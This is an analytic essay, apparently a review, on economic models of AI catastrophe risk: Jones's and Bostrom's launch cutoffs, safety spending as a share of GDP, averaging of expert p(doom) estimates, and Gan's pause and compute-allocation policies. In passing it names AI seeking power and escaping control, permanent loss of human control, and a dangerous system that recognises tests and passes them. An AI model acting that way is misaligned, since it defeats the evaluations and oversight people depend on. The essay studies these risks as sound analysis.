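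Critics mostly accept the weak links and dispute how long they will last. Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than in even the fast simulation, where growth reaches 13% by 2040. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) concludes that tasks which resist automation need not stop an explosion if the other tasks are automated quickly enough. It cites estimates, based on limited data, that AI research has so far yielded enough progress to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The economists surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and much less about how fast AI will improve. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore not be enough to determine V₁.

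The next table applies Jones's one-time-risk model to several of these growth rates. The calculations assume that the faster growth starts immediately and continues forever, which favors AI, especially in the first two rows.

| What successful AI brings | Cutoff, γ = 1 | Cutoff, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% growth (Acemoglu, rounded up) | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 2.7% growth (Aghion and Bunel) | 5% | 1.1% |
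| 10% growth | 36% | 4.9% |
| 30% growth | 67% | 6.3% |
| 2% growth and half the death rate | 28% | 26% |

With γ of 1, changing the growth assumption moves the cutoff from under 1% to two-thirds. With γ of 2, it moves the cutoff by six percentage points, and a planner should care much more about whether AI will extend lives than about how much it will raise growth. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) makes the similar point that health gains could matter more for human well-being than growth does.

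Pairing the low rows with a high p may describe a technology that nobody expects. Acemoglu's estimate dates from 2024 and concerns the tasks that AI models of that time could help with. An AI that adds 0.1 points to growth probably couldn't kill everybody, so p would be low too. Jones observes that large benefits and extinction risk are most likely to occur in the same circumstances. However, Jones also warns that weak links delay the benefits but may speed up the harms, because breaking one essential link is enough to do great damage. For example, someone could hack the financial system without first automating the rest of the economy.

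### What a year's delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, a figure Bostrom uses to argue that doing without superintelligence is itself dangerous. That is 62 million people a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. Counting only people now alive, one percentage point of extinction risk equals 82 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur in 16 months. If AI would prevent nearly all ordinary deaths, a 16-month delay has to lower the risk of extinction by roughly one percentage point to save as many lives as would be lost by waiting.

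Waiting does more harm than this in Bostrom's models. They use a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which matches an average of 40 remaining years but is more than three times the actual rate. The actual rate is lower because real populations are fairly young, and most of their deaths are decades away. If p is 20%, a year's delay in his undiscounted model is worthwhile only if it lowers p by at least about 1.9 percentage points. With the actual death rate, 0.5 points would be enough. His death rate therefore makes the case for launching within months instead of years look stronger than it is.

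Delay also postpones faster growth. If AI would raise growth from 2% to 10%, each year of delay leaves people about 8% poorer at every later date. The resulting welfare loss depends on γ, and we can compare it with the loss from lives lost to delay by expressing both as a share of the value of successful AI.

| Benefit postponed | Cost of one year's delay |
|---|---|
| 10% growth, γ = 2 | 0.2% |
| 10% growth, γ = 1 | 0.7% |
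| 10% growth and half the death rate, γ = 2 | 0.7% |
| 1,400-year lives, at the actual death rate | 0.7% |
| 1,400-year lives, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.4% |

(The first three rows use Jones's discount rate, the last two use none, and all of them suppose that the launch is certain to succeed.)

Counting a day's deaths as the result of a day's delay assumes that AI would prevent all of them. If it could prevent only half, the delay would cause half as many deaths. How soon the cures arrive after launch matters less. Bostrom expects that treatments discovered by systems just short of superintelligence would take years to pass clinical trials and reach most of the world. If the same were true after launch, and cures took ten years to arrive, a year's delay would still push them back by a year. The go/no-go cutoff would fall only from 97% to 96%, since most people would live long enough to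 benefit.

The cutoff depends much more on what medicine would achieve without superintelligence. The 97% figure rests on the assumption that medicine would not extend lives beyond today's life expectancy. If ordinary research, or specialised AI that poses no extinction risk, would instead deliver the same 1,400-year lives in 20 years' time, 61% of people now alive would survive to receive them, even at Bostrom's high death rate. V₀ would rise from 40 years to 865, and the cutoff would fall to 38%. With a 50% chance of that breakthrough, the cutoff would be 68%. Commenters complained that the paper models many rates of safety progress in detail but never assigns this possibility a probability. Their complaint is justified, because no other factual assumption in the go/no-go model can lower the cutoff as much without reducing AI's own benefits.

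Bostrom does treat the possibility as a variation on his main results. He says that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AI in 50 years, because no more people would die during the wait than now die in ten years. He considers such breakthroughs more plausible if superintelligence is several decades away. Treating them as a variation is reasonable if AI arrives within a few years, but the go/no-go comparison is with never launching, which would allow enough time for such breakthroughs.

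### Whether people want what the models count

The mathematician Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom measures benefits by people's well-being rather than by their preferences. He suggests that an average person would not accept a 95% risk, or even a 1% risk, of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000, and would think it mad to be asked. He offers this as a guess, not as survey evidence. If he is right, a planner who imposes the gamble on the grounds that people misunderstand their own interests is being paternalistic with everyone's life at stake.

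On a related view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond it adds little. If extra years had no value, only a better quality of life could justify any risk. The cutoff for acceptable risk would be 50% if AI made life twice as good, and zero if it left quality unchanged. Bostrom replies that people see little value in great age because it now brings illness, loneliness and lost abilities, problems he assumes AI would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

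The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living. It also counts against large quality weights, because someone who would give up at most one month in twelve for excellent health values a year in excellent health at most 9% more than a year in hospital-level health. Reluctance to give up even a month also gives little reason to predict that people would gamble all their remaining years.

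People also care what happens to others. Bostrom considers grandparents who would accept a delay for their grandchildren's sake, and answers that the young care about their elders too, so the two concerns roughly cancel. Haggstrom points out that this covers only people now alive, and that he also cares about later generations. Whatever the moral standing of those generations, living people's concern for them is left out when an analysis counts only the life-years of the living.

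The averages also don't show who gains. If only a tenth of humanity received 1,400-year lives and everyone else kept their 40 years, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the cutoff would be 77%. Nine people in ten would then be taking that risk without gaining any years. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should want AI soonest, since they have the least to lose and the least time to wait, but this follows only if they would receive the treatments.

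Bostrom also notes that p can stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. One commenter pointed out that the same formula would then favour killing 97% of people for certain if the rest each lived slightly more than 1,400 years. Most people would call that monstrous, but the gamble Bostrom models is arguably worse, because nobody is left if it goes wrong.

Bostrom's general defence is that his models isolate one set of considerations and do not on their own support any policy. Haggstrom doesn't accept this, because policymakers may take the numbers literally. He would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched a superintelligence, however many years of life it was expected to add.

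## The probability of catastrophe and the value put on a life

Using a risk cutoff to make a decision requires comparing it with p, and people disagree about p more than about any other factual input. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven public figures whose estimates differ by a factor of about 10,000, from under 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy).

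Only LeCun would go ahead under Jones's cutoff of 4.9%, which counts only faster growth and uses a γ of 2. About half the list would go ahead under his 29% cutoff, which also counts longer lives. Under Bostrom's 97% cutoff, everyone would go ahead except Yampolskiy and perhaps the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who puts p above 95%. So p matters less when the cutoff is close to zero or 100%, but in between it usually determines whether someone would go ahead.

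### What a lower p is worth

The amount worth spending on safety also depends on p, the probability of catastrophe. Jones begins his 2025 paper by calculating that if a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's US GDP per person (about $85,000), but it pays to protect the 40 or so years a person has left. Spread over 10 to 20 years, the cost is 5–10% of income a year.

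Real spending would remove only part of the risk, so Jones builds a model to find the best amount. A person divides income between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. After about ten years AI either kills everyone, with probability p(x), or doesn't. The person maximises

u(c) + (1 − p(x)) × βV

where V is the welfare from the rest of life and β discounts it for the wait. At the best choice, the last dollar spent on safety is worth as much as the last dollar consumed:

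u′(c) = −p′(x) × βV

Here −p′(x) is how much one more dollar lowers p. Economists call this a first-order condition. Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c) × c turns it into

x/c = [−p′(x) × x/p] × p × [βV/(u′(c) × c)]

The first bracket is the effectiveness of spending and the last is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption, so this is the three-part product Jones uses to get his cautious estimate of 1.8% of GDP.

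His full model gives a much larger answer of 15.8% of GDP a year, mainly because spending is more effective in it. At that level of spending, p has fallen from 1% to 0.67%, a further 1% increase in spending would lower it by 0.275%, and remaining life is worth about 103 years' consumption. Multiplying the three gives 0.19, or 19 cents on safety for every dollar consumed. (Life is worth less than the 180 years' consumption in the rough version because people will be ten years older when the risk arrives, and because consumption becomes more precious as they cut back.)

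The next table shows how the answer changes with p and the value of life. The rows for 5%, 10% and 20% come from solving Jones's equation for risks higher than those he reports.

| p without safety spending | Value of a life | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10 million | 0 |
| 0.5% | $10 million | 8.3% |
| 1% | $5 million | 8.3% |
| 1% | $10 million | 15.8% |
| 1% | $15 million | 20.2% |
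| 2% | $10 million | 23.2% |
| 5% | $10 million | 33% |
| 10% | $10 million | 40% |
| 20% | $10 million | 46% |

Halving either the probability of catastrophe (p) or the value of life gives 8.3%, because only their product affects spending. The one with the wider range of plausible values therefore matters more. Jones varies the value of life by a factor of three, from $5 million to $15 million, but published estimates of p vary by more than that.

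Disagreement about p changes recommended spending most when p is small. Below about 0.24%, no safety spending is worth its cost, but at 1% society should spend nearly a sixth of GDP. Above 1%, recommended spending rises more slowly, because each extra dollar removes less risk and comes out of a smaller budget for everything else. Two people who put p at 5% and 20% should therefore both want to spend at least a third of GDP, while two who put it at 0.1% and 1% would disagree about whether to spend anything.

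As a check on such large figures, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. The pandemic was also short, whereas his safety spending would last a decade. An earlier model of the same kind put the value of avoiding Covid at 28% of GDP. The pandemic response is therefore better evidence for spending a lot than for the exact shares in the table.

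### From 40 years of AI to none

A small change in p can also determine whether a planner uses AI at all. In the simpler model of *The A.I. Dilemma*, a planner with γ of 1 runs the AI for 40 years if the yearly extinction risk is 1%, but never starts if it is 2%.

The number of years works out at 1 divided by the yearly risk, minus 60, which shows what happens in between.

| Yearly extinction risk | Years of AI | Total risk accepted |
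|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% |
| 1.25% | 20 | 22% |
| 1.5% | 7 | 10% |
| 1.67% or more | 0 | 0 |

Oddly, the planner accepts a higher total risk when each year of AI is safer. Each year then offers more growth relative to its risk, so the planner keeps using AI for longer and the yearly risks add up to more.

The value of life has a similar effect. If a year of life were worth twelve years of consumption, which corresponds to a value of a statistical life of about $20 million, the planner would refuse the AI even at a yearly risk of 1%. If a year of life were worth three years of consumption, the planner would run the AI for 70 years. This value matters only when AI's benefit is extra consumption. When the benefit is longer lives, both the benefit and the risk are measured in years of life, so the dollar value of a year has little effect on the decision.

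Nobody can measure a yearly extinction risk precisely enough to distinguish 1% from 2%. The 40-year figure helps show how the model works, but a government couldn't use it to set a schedule.

### What the published estimates refer to

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. According to Jones, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the means were above 10%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) provides more recent forecasts, collected in May and June 2026 from AI experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public.

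Much higher figures appear in models of how to pace AI development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) takes 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and uses 25% as a lower case. Gan describes both as risk judgements, not estimates. Company leaders have given figures too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a range from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic.

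| Whose figure | Event | Period | Condition or policy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 100 years | None stated | 14.4% (mean) |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | Slow AI progress to 2030 | 2% (median) |
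| The same experts | The same | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 | 10% (median) |
| Gan | Permanent loss of human control over AI | 18 months | Development at full speed | 75% or 25% |
| Amodei | Something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | None stated | None stated | 10–25% |
| Jones | Extinction | About ten years | No safety spending | 1% (assumed) |

Each of these sources concerns a different event. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that "doom" can mean extinction, disempowerment or existential catastrophe, but it reports the researchers' 14.4% as extinction risk when their question also covered permanent disempowerment. "Loss of control" is just as ambiguous. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that official definitions differ on whether humans can regain control, and in their own classification only the strictest degree means extinction. Gan's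 version is permanent, but people might still be alive. If their lives would be worth living, an analyst who puts 75% into a formula that values catastrophe at zero overstates the loss.

The number of deaths can matter as much as the probability. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 at 5% if AI progress is rapid. That is about 2% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. Such a catastrophe could kill anywhere from a tenth of humanity to all of it, so each person's risk of death per decade is between 0.2% and 2%. In Jones's model, which counts only each person's own risk, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is zero at 0.2% and 23% of GDP at 2%.

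Other surveys set a far lower threshold for catastrophe. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years. These answers cannot be used as p, because losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026).

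Differences in time period are easier to correct for, at least in principle. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 1% per decade, the figure Jones assumes, so his baseline is less optimistic than it looks next to the survey estimates. But the risk may not be spread evenly. In Gan's scenario, all of it falls within 18 months, and three-quarters of the hazard comes in the second half of capability development. Anyone who expects this should assign all of p to the decade in which it happens.

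The probability of catastrophe and the benefits in the calculation also have to assume the same level of AI progress. In the institute's rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks, while in the slow one it is only a capable assistant. An analyst who assumes explosive growth or 1,400-year lives should therefore use the rapid scenario's 10%, not the 2%.

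The effect of policy is harder to separate out. Some of the institute's forecasters gave lower probabilities because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Using these forecasts to argue that regulation is unnecessary would be circular, because they already assume some regulation. Gan avoids this problem by stating which policy each probability assumes. The 75% applies to full speed, and a 12-month pause at the start would lower it to 40%.

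The probability of catastrophe hardly matters for some decisions. Gan asks whether extra computing power for safety research should come from customers or from research into stronger models. The answer changes at the same point whether the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75% or 25%, because both options reduce the same risk.

### Who gives the estimates

Surveys also differ in whom they reach. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that three-quarters of its respondents gave human-level AI more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. In the 2023 researcher survey, 38% gave a similar outcome at least a 10% chance. Epoch AI's respondents resembled junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community, so their pessimism may reflect who chose to take part. Their median forecasts of AI's scores on research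 benchmarks were mostly accurate, but this is only weak evidence that their estimates of catastrophe are accurate, because catastrophe depends on how societies and AI systems behave in conditions nobody has seen.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers one of the researchers' questions. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, a much narrower range than among human experts. This agreement adds little evidence because the models learned from overlapping collections of text, which probably include the surveys, so they are nothing like 241 independent experts.

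In *AI Risks* (September 2026), the Clark Center Forum, which polls academic economists, mentions "P(doom)" but then asks how worrying the AI investment boom is for the wider economy. Economists' views on that question are not evidence about the risk of extinction.

Some of the best-known estimates are too vague to use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's estimate as 46% without saying what the figure covers. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. That statement gives an event and a rough timeframe but no probability.

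### Averaging people who disagree

Suppose half of a group of experts put p at 0.1% and half put it at 20%. The ordinary average is about 10%, and the geometric average (for two numbers, the square root of their product) is 1.4%. Someone using Jones's 4.9% cutoff would refuse AI with the ordinary average and accept it with the geometric one. Switching from the ordinary to the geometric average would also lower the best level of safety spending from 40% of GDP to 19%, even though the experts' estimates are the same.

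The right average depends on why the experts disagree. One camp may understand AI while the other does not, with no way for an analyst to tell which. If each is equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average of 0.1% and 20%, or about 10%. The go/no-go formula should then use this average because the expected value of going ahead falls linearly with p.

A geometric average makes more sense if everyone is making a noisy estimate of the same quantity and tends to be wrong by some factor. A person who reaches p by multiplying the chances of several steps, such as AI seeking power, escaping control and then killing everyone, can easily be ten times too high or ten times too low. In a geometric average, an estimate that is ten times too high cancels one that is ten times too low.

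Both the ordinary average and the geometric average can give a single person too much influence. If nine experts say 0.1% and one says 90%, the ordinary average is 9%, almost all of it due to the one pessimist, while the geometric average is 0.2%. If nine say 10% and one says one in a million, the ordinary average is 9% and the geometric average is 3%. A single answer of exactly zero makes the geometric average zero, whatever the others say. The median avoids these problems but ignores how extreme the high answers are, which is why the researchers' medians can be 5% while their means exceed 10%.

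For decisions based on expected value, the ordinary average is usually the better choice, because the disagreement between someone who estimates a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and someone who estimates 20% looks more like a dispute about how AI works than like measurement error. An analyst can still give the two camps different weights. One who is 90% confident in the sceptics gets an average of 2.1%. The average falls below 1% only if the analyst is more than 95% confident in them, which is hard to justify when experts disagree this much.

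### Putting a price on extinction

Some analysts put a money value on extinction so that they can compare the benefits of safety measures with their cost. One approach is to count the property that would be lost. The world's total wealth is roughly $500 trillion, close to the $600 trillion at which Posner valued the loss from extinction. Valuing the roughly 8.2 billion people now alive at $10 million each, the figure US agencies use for an American, gives $82,000 trillion.

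That last figure applies an American price to people with much lower incomes. In the United States, $10 million is about 118 years of GDP per person. World GDP is roughly $120 trillion, so applying the same multiple everywhere gives a total of about $14,000 trillion. This method values the life of a person with a tenth of the average American income at $1 million, which many people would find offensive. Using one price for everyone avoids that, but it assumes poor people are willing to pay more than they actually are.

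The choice changes how effective a safety programme has to be to be worth its cost. The table below shows how far a $1 trillion programme would have to lower p to meet that standard.

| How extinction is priced | Total, in trillions | Fall in p needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| World wealth | $500 | 0.2 |
| Posner's method | $600 | 0.17 |
| Value of life in proportion to income | $14,000 | 0.007 |
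| US value for everyone alive | $82,000 | 0.0012 |

Wealth is a poor measure of the loss. It would give no weight to the death of someone who owns nothing, and it would value a life at about $60,000 on average, less than one year of US GDP per person. The extra pay Americans demand to accept small risks of death at work implies a far higher value per life.

The values based on lives have the opposite problem, since nobody could pay $82,000 trillion. This doesn't matter for a programme that lowers p by a hundredth of a percentage point, because it would cut each person's risk of dying by one in 10,000, and economists infer the value of a life from small changes like that. The multiplication doesn't work for large risks. It implies that removing a 20% risk would be worth $2 million to each American, or nearly 24 years of GDP per person. People can't give up that much and still have enough to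 live on, which is why spending in Jones's model levels off as p rises instead of growing in proportion to it.

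## How much a pause or safety spending lowers the risk

A high probability of catastrophe justifies spending or delay only if the money or time would lower that probability. Suppose the probability is 20% and somebody proposes waiting five years. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the wait is worthwhile if it brings the probability below about 10%, so a reduction to 19.9% would not be enough.

How much five years would achieve depends on how productive safety work is. Nobody has measured this, so analysts either assume a value or infer one from somebody's judgement.

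### What a year's GDP would buy

Jones describes the effect of spending with two numbers. The first, φ, is the share of the risk that unlimited spending could remove. The second, ξ, is the share of that removable risk that one year's GDP would remove. He sets both at one half. If p is 1%, half a percentage point is then beyond anyone's reach, and a year of US GDP (roughly $29 trillion) would remove half of the rest, or a quarter of a point. In symbols,

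p(x) = (1 − φ)p₀ + φp₀e^(−αx)

where p₀ is the risk without safety spending and x is the share of GDP spent each year until the risk arrives. If it arrives after T years, α is −T × ln(1 − ξ), or 6.93 at Jones's central values with T of ten.

| Removable share (φ) | Share of that removed by a year's GDP (ξ) | Best spending, share of GDP a year | Risk left, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 15.8% | 0.67% |
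| 0.2 | 0.5 | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 20.8% | 0.39% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 12.5% | 0.57% |

Recommended spending rises with φ, which enters the calculation only multiplied by p. It first rises and then falls as ξ increases. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk (ξ = 0.2), safety spending achieves little for its cost. If it would remove four-fifths (ξ = 0.8), a smaller budget achieves most of the possible reduction. Recommended spending peaks at just under 16% of GDP, when ξ is slightly below one half, which happens to be close to Jones's central value for ξ.

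The condition for spending nothing comes from looking at the first dollar. It isn't worth spending if

α × φ × p₀ × v < 1

where v is the value of remaining life, about 122 years' consumption after allowing for the ten-year wait. Jones approximates α by ξ × T. He also groups the other three terms into the willingness to pay to remove all the removable risk, which comes to 0.6 of a year's GDP. The condition becomes

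ξ × T × willingness to pay < 1

At his central values, the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If either φ or ξ were a fifth as large, the left side would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

However, these spending shares are too high for the values Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, but it lowers p by only a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. The error comes from the T in the condition. Spending a given share of GDP for ten years instead of one buys ten times as much safety at ten times the cost, but the model counts only one year of the cost.

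Counting the cost of all ten years removes T and lowers the left side from 3 to 0.3, so the best spending at a p of 1% is zero. Without Jones's approximation, the break-even p is about 2.4%. Each of his spending shares is then optimal at a p ten times as high: 8.3% of GDP at 5%, 15.8% at 10% and 23.2% at 20%. The argument for large safety budgets therefore still holds at the probabilities many AI researchers give, but at Jones's cautious 1% it holds only if spending is more productive or future people get some weight. Even at a p of 20%, no spending is justified if it could remove less than about 6% of the risk.

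All of this depends on a guess about what $29 trillion would achieve. The first few billion dollars might lower the risk much more than Jones's curve implies, since returns need not follow one smooth exponential from the first research grant to a year's GDP.

### How long to wait

Bostrom's model spends time instead of money. Safety research lowers p by a constant fraction each year, while people die at 2.5% a year, a rate that successful AI would cut to 0.07%. Write r for the rate at which p falls and m₀ and m₁ for the two death rates. Waiting a little longer pays as long as

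r × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

The left side is the fall in p. The first term on the right is the chance of dying during the wait and so missing a launch that would have succeeded, and m₁ is a small credit for the time lived meanwhile. Rearranging gives the level of risk at which to launch:

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If p starts below p*, launching at once is best. If p starts at a higher value, p₀, the best wait is ln(p₀/p*)/r years.

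| Yearly fall in p | Launch once p reaches | Wait if p starts at 20% | Wait if p starts at 50% | Wait if p starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 10 months | 1 year | 1.1 years |

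Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. When progress is slow, people die during a wait that barely lowers the risk, and when it is fast, the safety work is soon finished. If p starts at 50%, progress below 2.3% a year justifies no wait, and the longest justified wait, 9.6 years, comes at about 8% a year.

When we don't know how fast safety research lowers the risk, launching too early can be a worse mistake than waiting too long. Suppose p is 50% and safety research lowers it by either 1% or 10% a year. Launching at once gives people 700 more years of life on average. Waiting 9.4 years lowers that average to 612 if the true rate is 1%, but raises it to 910 if the true rate is 10%. Launching too early therefore means losing 210 years, and waiting too long means losing 88, so in this example the wait is worth trying even for someone who thinks slow progress is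 twice as likely as fast.

Using today's death rate instead of Bostrom's higher one would lengthen the 9.4-year wait to 20 years. The right figure is probably between the two.

### Pausing once the system exists

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Before anyone has built a superintelligence, researchers must work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once one exists, they can study it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress then, followed by diminishing returns. In one of his scenarios, p falls at 70% a year for 0.3 years, at 25% a year for the next year, at 5% a year for five years and at 2% a year after that.

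If such a system existed today, the best pause would be zero for a p of 1%, 3.6 months for 5%, 1.3 years for 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years for 80% or more. These figures also assume a 3% discount rate, a doubling of the quality of life, and a γ of 0.26 over life-years. The pauses end exactly when the phases do. After 1.3 years, p has fallen by nearly half and progress drops to 5% a year, which is too slow to justify more waiting unless p is still very high. The recommendation of "months or a small number of years" therefore simply reflects the assumed length of the burst, and there is no evidence yet on how long the burst would last.

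If society could also choose when the system arrives, Bostrom would often speed up its arrival and then pause, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose that by default the system is five years away and that safety research lowers p by 5% a year until then. For any starting p up to 50%, his best plan is to get the system immediately and then pause for up to 1.3 years. At 80%, it is to wait the full five years and pause afterwards as well.

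Skipping the preparation makes sense only if the later burst doesn't depend on it. Researchers who had spent five years building tools for inspecting AI systems might learn much more from the first superintelligence than researchers who had rushed. The plan also relies on the models' assumption that a catastrophe can happen only at launch, so that a finished system is harmless until then.

Bostrom also considers the case where nobody knows p but tests give some information about it. He starts with seven equally likely values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. Developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance that a system fails equals its current risk. Before counting the safety work, one pass would lower the average estimate from 50% to about 20%, and one failure would raise it to about 80%. The best plan is then a rule for responding to test results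 instead of a fixed date.

Across his eight scenarios, testing changes the average wait before launch by up to two years in either direction. In one scenario, it lengthens the wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. Testing never raises expected utility by more than 3.6%, partly because the tests are infrequent and crude. But the analysis may also overstate the benefit of testing, because a dangerous system that could recognise a test might pass every one.

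### Inferring productivity from a forecast

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* works backwards from the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. The group puts the chance of catastrophe at full speed at 75% for the 18 months between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. It judges that the chance would be about 40% if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it.

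Gan turns this into a productivity figure by treating the cap as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual pace. A probability of 75% corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386, and 40% to 0.511. The pause itself adds about 0.018 because even the first system is slightly dangerous. A year of research must therefore multiply all later hazard by 0.36, a cut of 8.3% for every month of research.

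That figure is only as reliable as the 40%, which describes a system of regulation whose benefits might come as much from stopping reckless decisions as from extra research. Solving Gan's equation again with other answers in place of the 40% shows how much the figure depends on it. The last column gives the risk after a better pause, also a year long and at the start, in which the lab moves its computing power from capability research to safety.

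| Judged risk under the cap | Later hazard removed by a month of research | Productivity relative to Gan's figure | Risk after the better pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11.0% | 1.36 | 7% |
| 40% | 8.3% | 1 | 15% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 0.70 | 26% |
| 60% | 3.6% | 0.43 | 43% |

A ten-point change in one forecast can halve the final risk or nearly double it, and few forecasters would claim they can distinguish a 40% chance from a 50% chance on a question like this.

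Gan's regulator must promise, without knowing how productive safety research is, that the combined monthly hazard from three companies will not exceed 0.049 and that no AI capability will be delayed by more than 12 months. Without safety research, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times that limit, so research has to halve it 5.8 times. At Gan's fitted productivity, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, for a total of at least 17.2 months, and the deadline allows 30 months. If productivity is below 57% of the fitted value, no policy can keep both promises.

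A policy Gan calls "learn-then-replay" keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the fitted figure. The lab puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follows the original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the lab puts the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe is 8% at the minimum productivity and 2% at the fitted productivity, compared with 75% at full speed.

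Under this policy, customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. A regulator who could rule out any productivity below the fitted figure could choose a version with 7.5 months of learning and a 4.1% loss, but its risk would be 8% instead of 2%. Gan doesn't weigh the lost services against the lower risk. If a catastrophe ended all services, customers would be better off under the 13% policy, because they could expect roughly 80% of the full five-year value, compared with little more than 25% at full speed.

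In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan looks at a smaller programme that delays nothing and takes computing power only from customers, who lose 11.5% of their services during the 18 months. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% for someone who starts with the lower estimate. The programme removes about half of the total hazard in both cases, but the chance of catastrophe falls by 24 percentage points in the first and 11 in the second. The proportion removed depends on safety productivity, while the reduction in percentage points also depends on p.

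### When a late pause raises the risk

Gan's model, unlike Bostrom's, makes an advanced system dangerous for as long as anyone operates it. Half of the hazard comes from running a system of a given capability and grows with time, and the other half comes from each step to a stronger one. A pause stops the second kind but prolongs the first. It lowers the total risk only if

monthly learning × hazard still ahead > hazard of standing still

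At the start of the 18 months, the left side is 0.086 × 1.386, or 0.119, and the right side is 0.002, so pausing is clearly worthwhile. The two sides are equal at month 15.9. A pause after that makes a catastrophe more likely, because the current system has become dangerous to run and little development remains for new knowledge to make safer. If the lab gives all its computing power to customers during the pause, the two sides are equal at month 14.8 instead.

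Bostrom prefers late pauses, while early ones work best in Gan's main scenario. They disagree partly about whether developers can safely hold a powerful system while studying it, and also about how research productivity changes. In the main scenario, Gan assumes that a month of research is as productive at the start as at the end and that its lessons never go out of date. If productivity tripled over the period and half of early knowledge became useless, the best time for a year-long pause would move from the start to month 9.2. Waiting until then would lower the final risk only from 30% to 27%, a small benefit that depends on a regulator starting the pause at the right time.

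Slowing down increases the risk of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, limiting capability research to 7.7% of computing power raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer at every dangerous level. Making researchers use AI models that are 21 months out of date raises it by 16.8 points, because most of that delay comes late.

Bostrom and others worry that computing power accumulated during a pause will make development leap forward when the pause ends. In Gan's model, this leap lowers the risk because the lab passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. A year's pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if researchers learn nothing. This result assumes that each step is equally risky at any speed. If rushed steps are disproportionately dangerous, as seems likely when people have less time to notice problems,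 the leap could raise the risk instead.

### Rivals and mutual pauses

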